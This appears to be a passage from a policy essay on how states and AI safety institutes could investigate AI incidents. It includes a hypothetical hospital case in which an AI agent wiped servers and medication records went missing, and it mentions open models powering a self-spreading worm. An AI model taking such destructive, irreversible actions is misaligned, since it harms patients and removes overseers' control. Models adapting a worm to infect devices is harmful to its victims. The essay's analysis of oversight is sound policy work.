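A state office could also investigate incidents. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, designed a process for Utah's AI policy office to handle incidents of biased decisions as well as unsafe advice, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. State officials would investigate together with developers and industry experts, and companies would pledge to publish the findings. The weakness is that the same office exempts these companies from some regulations so that they can try out their products, and it might have to conclude that it should never have granted an exemption.

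The hospital case would also go beyond an institute's expertise if a patient had died. CAISI could explain why the agent wiped the servers, but doctors would have to judge whether the missing medication records contributed to the death.

Incidents involving freely available models pose a different problem. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a worm, or self-spreading program, that adapts to each new device. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this work in arguing for independent reporting on open models and on agents outside the leading companies. AISI or CAISI could study the model behind such a worm without anyone's permission. But a testing agreement would not help either institute find the worm's victims or get their logs, and whoever released the worm would be unlikely to report it.
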